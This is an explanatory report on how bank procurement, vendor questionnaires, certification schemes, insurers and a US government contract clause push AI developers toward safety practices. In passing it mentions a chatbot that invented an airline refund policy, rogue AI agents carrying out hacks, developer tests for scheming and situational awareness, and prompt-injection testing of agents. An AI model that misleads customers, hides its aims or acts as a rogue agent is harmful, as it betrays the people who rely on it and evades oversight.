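# Corporate buyers, government procurement and insurers as sources of pressure on AI safety practice

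## How a customer or an insurer can change what an AI developer does

Companies and governments that buy artificial intelligence, and insurers that cover the losses it causes, can influence how AI developers handle safety without waiting for a legislature to act. A buyer can reject a product that lacks a particular safeguard, and an insurer can refuse to cover the developer or charge it a higher premium.

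A developer trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. A deployer uses the model in its own work or products. Some deployers are also regulated customers, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, which must answer to a supervisor or to the law for the suppliers they choose. An insurer may cover the developer, the deployer or both, and promises to pay for certain losses in return for a yearly premium.

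### One sale, from request to contract

Suppose a US bank wants an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself, to answer customers' questions and move money between their accounts. The bank is both the deployer and a regulated customer. It will put the purchase through third-party risk management, the process by which an organisation checks and monitors its suppliers. American banks usually base this process on the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued in 2023.

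The bank first plans what the agent will have access to, who will oversee the supplier, and how it would manage a switch to another supplier. At this stage, it can include safeguards as conditions in its request to suppliers.

The bank then carries out due diligence on the supplier, usually with a questionnaire. It reviews the supplier's security tests, incident reporting process, insurance and dependence on subcontractors, as well as independent auditors' reports on its internal controls.

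Then the two sides negotiate a contract. The bank may ask for a right to audit the supplier, prompt notice of security breaches, and an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the bank for damage the supplier causes. It may also ask that any cap on the supplier's liability be in proportion to what the bank could lose, and that the bank's regulator be able to examine the supplier's work. The bank then monitors the supplier for as long as the relationship lasts.

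Often the bank buys from a software company that pays to use the developer's model in its own product, so the bank has no direct dealings with the developer. The bank can still impose requirements on the developer through a flow-down clause, a term that the supplier must include in its contracts with its own subcontractors. The law firm Holland & Hart, in *AI Vendor Risk*, treats such terms as an ordinary part of supplier contracts and notes that several of a company's vendors may depend on the same model.

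A bank can require an AI developer that supplies it to hold specified types and amounts of insurance and to prove it. To get that proof, the developer has to apply for a policy, and the insurer asks its own questions and sets its own conditions. The bank's requirement can therefore lead the developer to adopt a safeguard that the insurer asked about, even if the bank never thought to.

All of this assumes that the bank has some leverage over the developer, and it may have little. The Federal Reserve guidance recognizes that suppliers may refuse site visits or withhold information, and that banks may have "limited negotiating power". A bank in that position can look for the information elsewhere, add its own controls, negotiate jointly with other banks, accept the risk, or switch suppliers. Only switching suppliers is sure to lose the developer the sale. Bank regulators have seen this problem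 with core service providers, the firms that run banks' basic account systems. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the regulators' complaint that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Banks would presumably have just as little leverage over a developer whose model few of them felt able to do without.

### Why regulated customers ask

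Banks ask because, under the 2023 guidance, a bank's use of outside suppliers "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate safely and lawfully. If the AI agent sends money to the wrong account, the examiner will treat it much as if the bank's own staff had made the error.

That principle looks secure, but in September 2026 the regulators proposed replacing the 2023 text with less detailed guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a shorter document that drops the lists of factors to consider in contract negotiation and monitoring, and defers more to a bank's "reasonable judgment". Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do in regulated activities. The proposal is open for comment until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk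 Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 text still stands, though neither version is binding. Without the lists, banks may well ask their suppliers fewer questions.

American bank supervisors are still working out how to oversee AI. Guidance on model risk in April 2026 excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). By September the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, gave its own examiners a framework that ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication (OCC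 2026). Under this framework, a crude agent that can start payments could present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, but a bank that expects examiners to ask about its AI vendors has a reason to question those vendors first.

European financial firms have less freedom over contract terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes certain terms compulsory in their contracts with technology suppliers, including audit and access rights. One telecoms and IT supplier questioned whether those terms applied to it, because it already came under a separate EU cybersecurity law. The EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, EIOPA, rejected that argument in answer *3501* (2026). The financial firm remains fully responsible and must get the terms into the contract, whatever the supplier's status under other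 law. This helps the firm negotiate, since it can truthfully tell the supplier that it cannot drop the terms.

Courts also put pressure on buyers, including those that no regulator supervises. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts the case of Jake Moffatt. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy, refused to pay, and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Google had built the system it deployed. Air Canada's position is more common, and deployers in that position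 have good reason to ask their suppliers about accuracy and for an indemnity against wrong answers.

### Liability and insurance in plain words

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under negligence, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A developer can respond that it followed accepted good practice, so a safeguard can help its defense even when the safeguard fails. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay even if it was careful, so a safeguard saves it money only by preventing harm.

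The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, but only for defective products. It covers software and, according to the European Parliament's summary, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products*, claims are limited to individuals and to physical harm, property damage and lost data. A withdrawn companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have required proof of fault, but it would also have covered purely financial losses and let companies claim. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls in October for legislation to fill the gap.

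Insurance turns the risk of a large, uncertain bill into a premium, the regular price of the policy. The insurer pays claims up to the policy limit, and the policyholder bears any loss above it. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover. Because the insurer pays for covered losses, it has reason to care how the policyholder behaves. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists ways insurers can influence that behaviour: they can require applicants to meet a safety standard, charge safer applicants less, audit or monitor policyholders, and refuse a claim if the policyholder broke the terms.

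Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that policyholders take less care once someone else bears the loss. It makes the world safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk more than make up for this. Trout's longer paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), examines the difference between the two, called the net regulatory effect.

Trout expects the effect to be positive where policyholders were previously taking too little care, and thinks this is true of AI developers. They are racing one another, and much of the benefit of any safety research a developer pays for goes to its rivals. A big enough disaster would also leave them judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay for the harm. A developer with $5 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can lose only the $5 billion, so it gives little weight to the rest. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, but did the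 research before taking the job. The essay responds to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that reward safety.

Both the demand for insurance and its pricing depend on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a group advising the state on AI policy. A developer that does not expect to pay for some harm has no reason to insure against it. Making insurance compulsory by law would not fix this, because premiums would stop tracking the risk if nobody could collect for the harm.

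### A decision rule

A simple rule shows how these pressures add up for a developer. It is an illustration, with invented figures, and nobody has estimated it from data. A developer adopts a safety practice when

v × m × S + D > C

S is the developer's yearly sales to buyers who require the practice, m is its profit margin on those sales, and v is the chance that it loses a sale because it lacks the practice. D is the yearly insurance benefit from adopting the practice, such as a lower premium, and C is the practice's yearly cost.

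A hypothetical developer with $20 million of such sales and a 60% margin has $12 million of profit at stake. The practice costs it $2 million a year and brings no insurance benefit.

| Sales to buyers who require it (S) | Chance that lacking it loses the sale (v) | Expected gain | Cost (C) | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | 0.3 | $3.6m | $2m | Adopts the practice |
| $20m | 0.1 | $1.2m | $2m | Gives a paper answer |
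| $0 | any | $0 | $2m | Nothing |

A paper answer is a policy document or carefully worded reply that satisfies the questionnaire without changing the engineering. It costs far less than $2 million and works as long as buyers rarely check. The tipping point in this example is a v of one in six.

All the buyers in the table's first two rows "require" the practice, but the developer's behaviour depends mostly on v, that is, on whether they would find out that it was missing and then leave. A bank that documents the gap and accepts the risk has followed the guidance without changing v.

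D can decide a close case. At a v of 0.1, an insurance benefit of a little over $0.8 million a year would be enough. With no sales to buyers who care, the benefit would have to exceed $2 million. But D is above zero only if the insurer treats a developer with the practice better than one without it. Trout concedes that insurers may base prices on crude measures such as company size and scale of deployment. That would still discourage reckless growth, since premiums would rise with activity, but it would not give developers a reason to adopt any particular safeguard. Insurers also cannot offer a discount for reducing a risk they have not priced, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on how insurers might handle AI agents, found that most of their exposure is silent cover, in policies whose wording neither includes nor excludes losses from AI.

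The rule leaves out regulation, reputation, uninsured liability, and the beliefs of the people who run the company. It also assumes that buyers want the safeguard or are indifferent to it. If a buyer objects to it, the sales term becomes negative, and the developer loses money by keeping the safeguard.

### Protecting the buyer and protecting everyone else

Some safeguards protect the buyer, such as careful data handling that keeps a bank's records from leaking and accuracy testing that keeps its chatbot from inventing policies. Others protect third parties, meaning people outside the contract. (In "third-party risk management", the third party is the supplier.) These safeguards include limits on dangerous capabilities, such as measures that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and controls that keep autonomous agents from breaking into other organisations' computers.

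Holland & Hart's advice on AI vendors shows what buyers focus on. The firm advises them to ask about explainability, bias, accuracy, the sources of training data, and whether the vendor trains on customers' inputs, but it does not mention dangerous capabilities. Nearly every item protects the buyer from a lawsuit, a leak or a bad decision.

This is sensible for the buyer. A bank that insists on strong protections against weapons misuse uses up its own bargaining power, and perhaps pays a higher price, while the benefit spreads across the whole population, including rival banks. The people likely to misuse the model are mostly other customers of the developer. The safeguard may even make the product slightly worse for the bank, if the model starts refusing legitimate questions about hacking from the bank's security team. In the rule, v for such a practice is probably close to zero, even among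 buyers who are strict about everything else.

The law affects which safeguards a buyer has reason to ask for. Bias in lending harms applicants rather than the bank, but banks ask about it because they can face discrimination claims. A bank also cares a great deal about controlling an agent that acts in its name and can move its customers' money. It has much less reason to care about an agent that does damage while the developer is still testing it. Jahangir describes a debate in Europe over who should be responsible for such damage.

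Contracts cannot close this gap. As Weil and Arnold explain, developers, users and the firms between them can divide liability by contract, but a stranger who gets hurt is not a party to that contract. The stranger has a claim only where the law provides one. The new EU directive does so for the harms it covers, and Product Law Perspective (2026) advises companies that no contract can exclude or limit that liability. In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators pressed this autumn for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, with attacks by rogue agents in mind, as Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

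If strangers can sue a developer for harm, the developer's insurer has a financial interest in keeping them safe, which the bank does not. Trout compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but isn't paid for doing so, and therefore spends too little on brick. A company that insures most of the street does benefit from that protection, because it pays fewer claims when fewer houses burn.

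## What corporate buyers ask AI suppliers, and how answers are checked

Banks, hospitals and universities send their AI suppliers long questionnaires, mostly about risks to the buyers themselves. The standard forms have hundreds of questions about matters such as encryption, access rights and personal data, and a few about AI agents. Hardly any are about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, or whether its developer has tested it for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims that its developer and users do not share. Suppliers fill in the forms themselves, and few buyers audit many of their suppliers.

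### From request to yearly review

A purchase usually begins with an intake form from an employee who wants a tool. The buyer first has to find out whether the product contains AI. American universities can use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), a free questionnaire that the education-technology association EDUCAUSE helped create. According to HECVAT Pro's *AI Features & Implementation Plans*, one screening question asks whether the product uses AI now or will within a year. A supplier that only calls another company's model, such as OpenAI's, has to answer yes.

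Some buyers excuse suppliers from the AI questions if the AI is optional. The American Civil Liberties Union wrote its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) for its own purchases, and suppliers don't have to fill it in if the customer can turn the AI features off completely. That gives suppliers a reason to build an off switch, which would be a modest but real change to the product.

The buyer then tiers the risk, estimating how much damage a failure could do and choosing a longer or shorter review to match. The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), which the membership organisation Shared Assessments sells to third-party risk managers, comes in several lengths for this reason. According to Wolfia's *What Is a SIG Questionnaire?* (2026), SIG Core has 627 questions and SIG Lite has 128. Financial firms also have a workbook specific to generative AI, the *Generative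 AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) from FS-ISAC, a body through which they share information about cyber threats. It covers the process from choosing an assessment to filing the final report.

The tier depends mainly on how the buyer will use the product, much as in the OCC's framework for bank examiners. This is reasonable for the buyer, but it means that a model's most dangerous abilities have little effect on how closely anyone examines its developer.

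The supplier's security or sales staff then write the answers. According to Wolfia, they draw on existing company documents, such as security policies, incident response plans and auditors' reports. Buyers with good forms also ask for evidence. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) prints weak and strong sample answers next to its questions. In a weak answer on bias, the supplier says it has removed bias with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of a model's output. In a strong answer on data, the supplier names the base model and says that the product looks things up in about 500 internal policy documents and that no student data is used for training.

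Purdue can check some of that. It knows which documents it handed over, and it can write the promise about student data into the contract. But in the strong answer, the supplier also says that OpenAI trained the base model on public data. The supplier is only repeating OpenAI's claim, which neither it nor Purdue can easily verify. Specific answers are easier to check than vague ones, but they can still be wrong.

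Many software contracts contain a clause that cancels earlier statements, so a supplier's promise may not be binding if it appears only in a spreadsheet. A careful buyer therefore copies the important answers into the contract as warranties. The contract may also forbid the supplier to train on the buyer's data and require notice before the supplier switches to a different model.

Security, privacy and legal reviewers can usually hold up a purchase, but a senior executive or risk committee can usually overrule them by accepting the risk in writing. Companies generally do not publish how often reviews end in refusal. Refusal rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because some suppliers fix problems before the decision and others never apply because they expect to fail.

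After the purchase, buyers typically repeat part of the review every year, or less often for low-risk suppliers. Developers release new models more often than that, so a form completed in January may describe a model that the supplier replaced in March. Unless the contract requires notice, the buyer may not learn of the change until the next review.

### What the standard forms ask

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body for cloud security, publishes the most detailed of the main questionnaires, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). The CSA asks suppliers to assess themselves against a list of controls (specific safeguards, such as encrypting stored data) and to justify their answers with evidence. The questionnaire has 320 questions on 247 controls in 18 subject areas, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026).

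The control titles roughly show what the form covers. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists all 243 titles from an earlier edition, which can be grouped as follows.

| Subject | Controls | Share of 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy (11 areas, from encryption to model security) | 167 | 69% |
| Other areas, such as governance, audit, staffing and supply chain | 76 | 31% |
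| Titles in any area that name agents or human supervision | 3 | 1% |
| Titles in any area that name dangerous capabilities or misalignment | 0 | 0% |

The later edition has four more controls. Judging by the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, three cover data centres and one covers logging. There are dedicated controls for data-centre cabling and for keeping confidential material off unattended desks, but none for testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon.

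Counting titles can miss relevant content, though, and the text of the controls is a little more encouraging. Under the control on agents' security boundaries, auditors confirm that the developer has defined restrictions on agentic use, has passed them on to the companies that build on its model, and can detect attempts to override them. The human supervision control calls for "human oversight and control of the AI system". Another control requires a regular assessment of the system's ethical, societal and security impacts, which an auditor could interpret broadly enough to include weapons. A further control calls for guardrails but doesn't specify what they should prevent. An audit note about sandboxing (running AI tools in an isolated environment) mentions "alignment testing processes" alongside content filtering and the prevention of harmful output.

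A developer could pass all of these without ever measuring a dangerous capability. Most suppliers complete the form without an auditor. When there is one, the result depends on who it is, because the wording is so general.

Some of the security questions do protect outsiders, and this is probably where buyers' self-interest benefits the public most. The form has 13 controls on model security, and Bregkou says these cover the protection of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. Buyers care about break-ins at the developer because their own data may leak, but the same controls also protect the public from thieves who could run a stolen model without the developer's restrictions.

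The SIG is harder to examine because Shared Assessments licenses the questions for $7,000 a year, according to its *SIG EV Questionnaire*. Artificial intelligence is one of its 21 risk domains, along with areas such as network security, privacy and human resources. The AI domain dates from the 2024 edition, according to *SIG 2024* by Mitratech, a software firm that licenses the questionnaire. Mitratech's *SIG 2026* reports that the 2026 edition added no domains but linked its AI questions to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Shared Assessments' announcement, *Coming Soon*, says the link lets a buyer assess a supplier's AI practices for "fairness, transparency, and accountability". A question about dangerous capabilities could fit those aims, but they don't indicate that the SIG includes one.

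Shared Assessments also matches its questions to the 2023 American banking guidance and the EU's DORA, so a bank that sends the SIG can show its examiner that it asked about the expected topics. The 2026 edition adds questions about suppliers' own critical dependencies. If enough suppliers answered them well, a bank could discover that five of its vendors rely on one developer's model.

HECVAT covers AI more briefly. SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?* lists 321 questions in seven sections for the current version. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4* (2025) lists 32 AI questions, about a tenth of the form, which a supplier sees only if its product uses AI. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* describes the purpose as a detailed picture of a company's cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance.

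Newer forms follow the same pattern, though at least one covers AI agents. ProcessUnity, which runs another standard questionnaire, scheduled an AI section of eight controls for March 2026, including logs of model versions and data retention rules. Risk Ledger, a shared platform for questioning suppliers, asks whether a company lets machine-learning models or AI agents act "without a human reviewing or approving the outcome first". This question concerns the supplier's own operations, and a supplier can answer yes and explain.

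Developers can be asked about misalignment directly, as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, did in a survey of AI companies. In one question in its *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the institute asked whether outside safety tests came before or after a model's broad use inside the company. One answer option referred specifically to tests for cyber-offence, situational awareness (roughly, whether a model can tell that it is being tested) and scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. OpenAI answered that its external tests finished after broad internal deployment, while xAI answered that its tests finished before.

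OpenAI gave the less flattering answer. A bank could already put the same question in its own form, but most of its suppliers are software companies that rent a model and would not know the answer. CSA's guidance already separates the duties of model providers from those of companies that build applications on their models, so a shared form could direct the question to the model provider.

### What certificates add and leave out

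A certificate lets a supplier show every customer the result of a single outside audit. This reduces the repetitive questioning that suppliers dislike and gives buyers the independent evidence they want. Three certificates come up most often in AI purchases.

| | Who checks | What they check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | Controls over security, plus optional subjects such as privacy | Usually every year |
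| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Whether the company has a system for managing AI and follows it | Three-year certificate with yearly audits |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC runs technical tests; separate firms audit | How an AI agent behaves under attack, plus policies and procedures | Tests at least quarterly, controls yearly |

SOC 2 is, strictly speaking, a report in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the firm judges whether the controls were sensibly designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, it also samples records from a period of several months to see whether staff followed the controls. The supplier chooses which of its systems to include and which optional subjects to add. A Type 2 report is decent evidence for a buyer worried about leaks, but it contains almost nothing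 about how a model behaves.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an AI-specific management standard that doesn't require models to reach any particular score. The auditor looks for things like a policy, named people in charge, and an assessment of the system's effects on individuals and society, then checks that the company acts on what it finds. A developer can run tests for dangerous capabilities under the standard, but it can also follow the standard without them if it can defend its decision that they aren't needed. In Bregkou's comparison, the standard fully covers 145 of the 247 controls in CSA's form and misses only five entirely.

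AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, is the only one of the three built around attacking the product. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also works in insurance. A reseller's AWS Marketplace listing, *axigetik*, gives 51 requirements under six principles, one of which is "Society", so the standard has at least some scope to cover harm to outsiders. According to Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard, AIUC first helps the applicant fix its gaps. AIUC then tests the system in production for faults such as invented facts, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. Finally, Schellman or another authorised firm carries out the audit. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same service.

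Schellman stresses that it is only an independent assessor and does no consulting. That independence covers the audit, but AIUC owns the standard, coaches the applicant and runs the tests. AIUC's mix of roles is awkward, so a buyer should ask to see the test results as well as the certificate. Still, attacking a running system every quarter gives much better evidence than reviewing its paperwork once a year.

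AIUC-1 also deliberately leaves a lot to other standards. Bregkou finds that it omits 104 of CSA's 247 controls, and that 97 of those cover general company security, which AIUC-1 defers to SOC 2 and a related ISO standard. A buyer who also wants general security certified therefore needs a second certificate. HITRUST, which certifies the security of AI systems, warns that certified organisations will still have to deal with privacy, ethics and transparency separately.

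Similar labels can also mean very different amounts of checking. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) awards "STAR for AI Level 1" to suppliers that complete and submit the AI-CAIQ. An enhanced version of Level 1 requires the answers to pass an automated review, and outside auditors are not involved until Level 2. CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), last updated in June 2025, shows that OpenAI has a Level 1 self-assessment on the older, general cloud questionnaire. Under CSA's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, auditors should confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits.

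### Whether the answers are true, and whether they change anything

The best available figures suggest that most buyers do little checking. State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* summarises a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations by the ethics consultancy Ethisphere and two partners. Only 14% had audited at least half of their vendors, and 15% had AI clauses in their codes of conduct for vendors. Ethics and compliance teams answered the survey, and 84% of them were directly responsible for third-party risk, so they should have known about any audits. But security teams might run checks that compliance teams don't count as audits. The sample is also small and provides little evidence of how banks differ from other buyers.

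A score can look more reliable than it is when nobody checks the supplier's answers. Craciun's *Vendor Assessment (HECVAT)* reports that Socrative, a classroom software product, scored 89% on the institutional evaluation, 92% on the high-risk questions and 83% on privacy. The HECVAT workbook calculates these percentages from Socrative's own answers, so exaggerating would raise a supplier's score. Socrative's scores may well be accurate, and many suppliers publish less.

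Nobody appears to have published a study comparing suppliers' completed AI questionnaires with an independent measurement, such as a penetration test or an evaluation of the model. Suppliers have a reason to avoid outright lies, since a customer may sue over a false statement. That probably pushes them towards answers that are true but vague, like the weak ones in Purdue's examples, so a study would have to score vagueness as well as falsehood.

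The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) graded nine AI developers on 37 indicators plus a survey. Anthropic came top with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute is a non-profit with strong views about AI risk, and it chose the indicators, so the grades are partly a matter of judgement. Even a perfect index would be a poor test of whether developers answer buyers' forms honestly, because the index and the forms cover different things. A developer could tell the whole truth about its encryption, earn every certificate above and still fail on the institute's "existential safety" measure.

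The evidence that questionnaires change suppliers' behaviour is even thinner. They clearly change what suppliers write down, as in OpenAI's public self-assessment and Socrative's scores. Certification is the most likely route to a change in the product, because applicants have to close gaps before the audit. Schellman's account of AIUC-1 includes this step and mentions technical changes, but it is marketing material that describes the intended process. It gives no figures on how many gaps applicants closed and doesn't show whether they would have closed them anyway. To know more, researchers would have to track suppliers before and after a large customer started asking questions, and compare them with similar suppliers that were not asked.

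Refusals to buy would be stronger evidence. Companies have rejected AI tools over confidentiality. Samsung, for example, barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar services in 2023 after employees had pasted in sensitive code. But there seems to be no well-documented case of a private company refusing or dropping a model because its developer had neglected dangerous capabilities or misalignment. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence, since purchasing decisions are confidential and rejected suppliers have no reason to publicize them. If developers have lost sales this way, only their own sales staff would know, and the content of the standard forms makes it unlikely that they have lost many.

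### Bargaining power

A small customer of a large developer mostly accepts the standard contract. It can send a 600-question form and receive a link to a web page in reply. EDUCAUSE Review's *AI Procurement in Higher Education*, which draws on interviews with 12 chief information officers, other IT leaders and procurement staff, opens with the story of Lila, seemingly a composite character. At a prestigious research university, she negotiated special deals easily because vendors liked to advertise the connection. Vendors have no such interest in her new, lesser-known college, which can't afford licences for everyone. Lila wants a discount, and a college that asked a developer to change how it trains or tests its models would presumably have even less success.

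The shortage of alternatives makes this worse, because a threat to leave works only if the buyer has a better supplier to go to. On existential safety, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F, so a buyer that required a C could not use any of them. Grades for safety frameworks, the companies' written plans for handling severe risks, vary more, from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, which gives buyers a real choice. Buyers can therefore put more pressure on the weaker developers to catch up than on the leaders to go further.

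The usual reply is that buyers can act together or let the biggest of them lead. A safeguard often costs a developer about the same whether it benefits one customer or thousands. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a safeguard costs $2 million a year and a typical customer spends $50,000 at a 60% margin. Losing one customer costs the developer $30,000 in profit, which is cheaper than building the safeguard. If 2,000 such customers ask, $60 million of profit is at stake, and the safeguard pays for itself if 67 of them, about one in thirty, would otherwise leave. A single customer spending $10 million a year could get the same result alone if its threat to leave was believable.

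Many buyers already use shared questionnaires. Shared Assessments reports that thousands of organisations use the SIG, and Schellman's chief executive credits AIUC-1 to a consortium of more than 60 enterprise security leaders. A question added to a form like these would reach every large developer within a year or so, with almost no work for any individual buyer, and each developer would have to answer it only once.

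Buyers who share a form agree on what to ask, but each still decides alone whether a bad answer matters. Leaving a supplier is a burden that each would rather another customer took on. If buyers jointly refused to buy from a supplier, they could breach competition law, which restricts group boycotts in many countries. Arrangements for sharing answers can also end. SaltyCloud reports that HECVAT's central index of completed assessments closed in July 2025, and colleges and vendors now exchange forms directly.

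When buyers pool their questions, the result also reflects the priorities they share. Security officers from 60 companies will readily agree on questions about data leaks because they all fear leaks, but none of them has a budget for preventing a pandemic. A question about dangerous-capability tests would probably have to come from outside the group, for example from a bank regulator, an insurer or a government buyer.

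## What government contracts require of AI suppliers

The US federal government buys AI largely on terms it writes itself. Since 19 October 2026 its central purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), has had a standard clause for large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and most AI agents. It requires suppliers to tell the government when a change weakens a model's guardrails, and lets the government test the model and stop using it. But the clause sets no minimum level of guardrails, and most of its terms concern data, foreign control and political neutrality.

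### From executive order to contract term

An executive order binds federal agencies but not the companies that sell to them, so its requirements apply to a company only through a contract. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, usually implements the order by issuing a memorandum on what agencies must demand from suppliers. Agencies then draft clauses, and contracting officers, the officials who can sign for the government, put them into requests for bids and into contracts.

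OMB issued two such memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it. Under M-25-21, an agency must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency can hardly do this without the supplier's help. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, describes GSA's clause as an application of M-25-22, which directed agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* also links M-25-22 to the clause's ban on training models with government data.

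In December 2025, OMB issued memo M-26-04 to carry out a July executive order on "woke AI". The order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning truthfulness on factual questions and ideological neutrality. Vendors must document how their models meet these principles. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists possible disclosures, including scores on tests of bias, honesty and accuracy, and any controls that a reseller has added to another company's model. The firm advises contractors to write the same demands into their own contracts with LLM developers.

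M-26-04 exempts national security systems, which include many military and intelligence systems. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences, which makes practical sense because an agency that downloads a free model has no seller to ask for documents. Neither exemption reduces safety much, since the memorandum is about bias and accuracy and has little bearing on dangerous capabilities.

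GSA brought its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, into force through a class deviation, an approved departure from its published regulations for a whole class of contracts. The text is in memo RGO-2026-01, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), first issued in January as part of a general rewrite of GSA's purchasing rules. GSA added the AI clause in late September. Contracting officers have to use the deviation text until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. They may add it to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the supplier something in return.

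This route is quick, but GSA could withdraw the clause just as quickly, and developers have to allow for that when deciding whether to build something expensive to satisfy it.

### How the clause changed between March and October

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. The government had recently fallen out with Anthropic over military uses that the developer wanted to rule out, a dispute that Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls a "very public breakup". The draft would have given the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company providing the model.

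The draft added that complying would not require retraining a model or altering its weights. The ban therefore applied mainly to usage policies and to the filters that developers place around a model. Refusals learned in training would presumably have been allowed. The distinction is awkward because developers often implement the same policy in both training and filters.

The March draft also required suppliers to report changes that weakened safety guardrails, while forbidding them to enforce some of the guardrails they had. The buying agency and the supplier could have agreed to change either term for a particular order, but not the neutrality principles or the rule that suppliers use only American AI. This suggests that those two mattered more to GSA.

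The second draft, published on 17 June, dropped the ban on refusals, as Wiley reported in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). It also narrowed the government's licence, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the draft replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for American AI, and gave suppliers a right to written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ended a contract for cause. But the neutrality terms became stricter, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins's comparison of the drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

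GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the neutrality principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, but GSA kept it and cut it back again.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
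| Where it applies | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | American AI preferred | Terms on origin and foreign control, with an exception for some open models |
| Neutrality | No "ideological dogmas" | Stricter than in March | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
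| When the government may suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Same as March | At any time |
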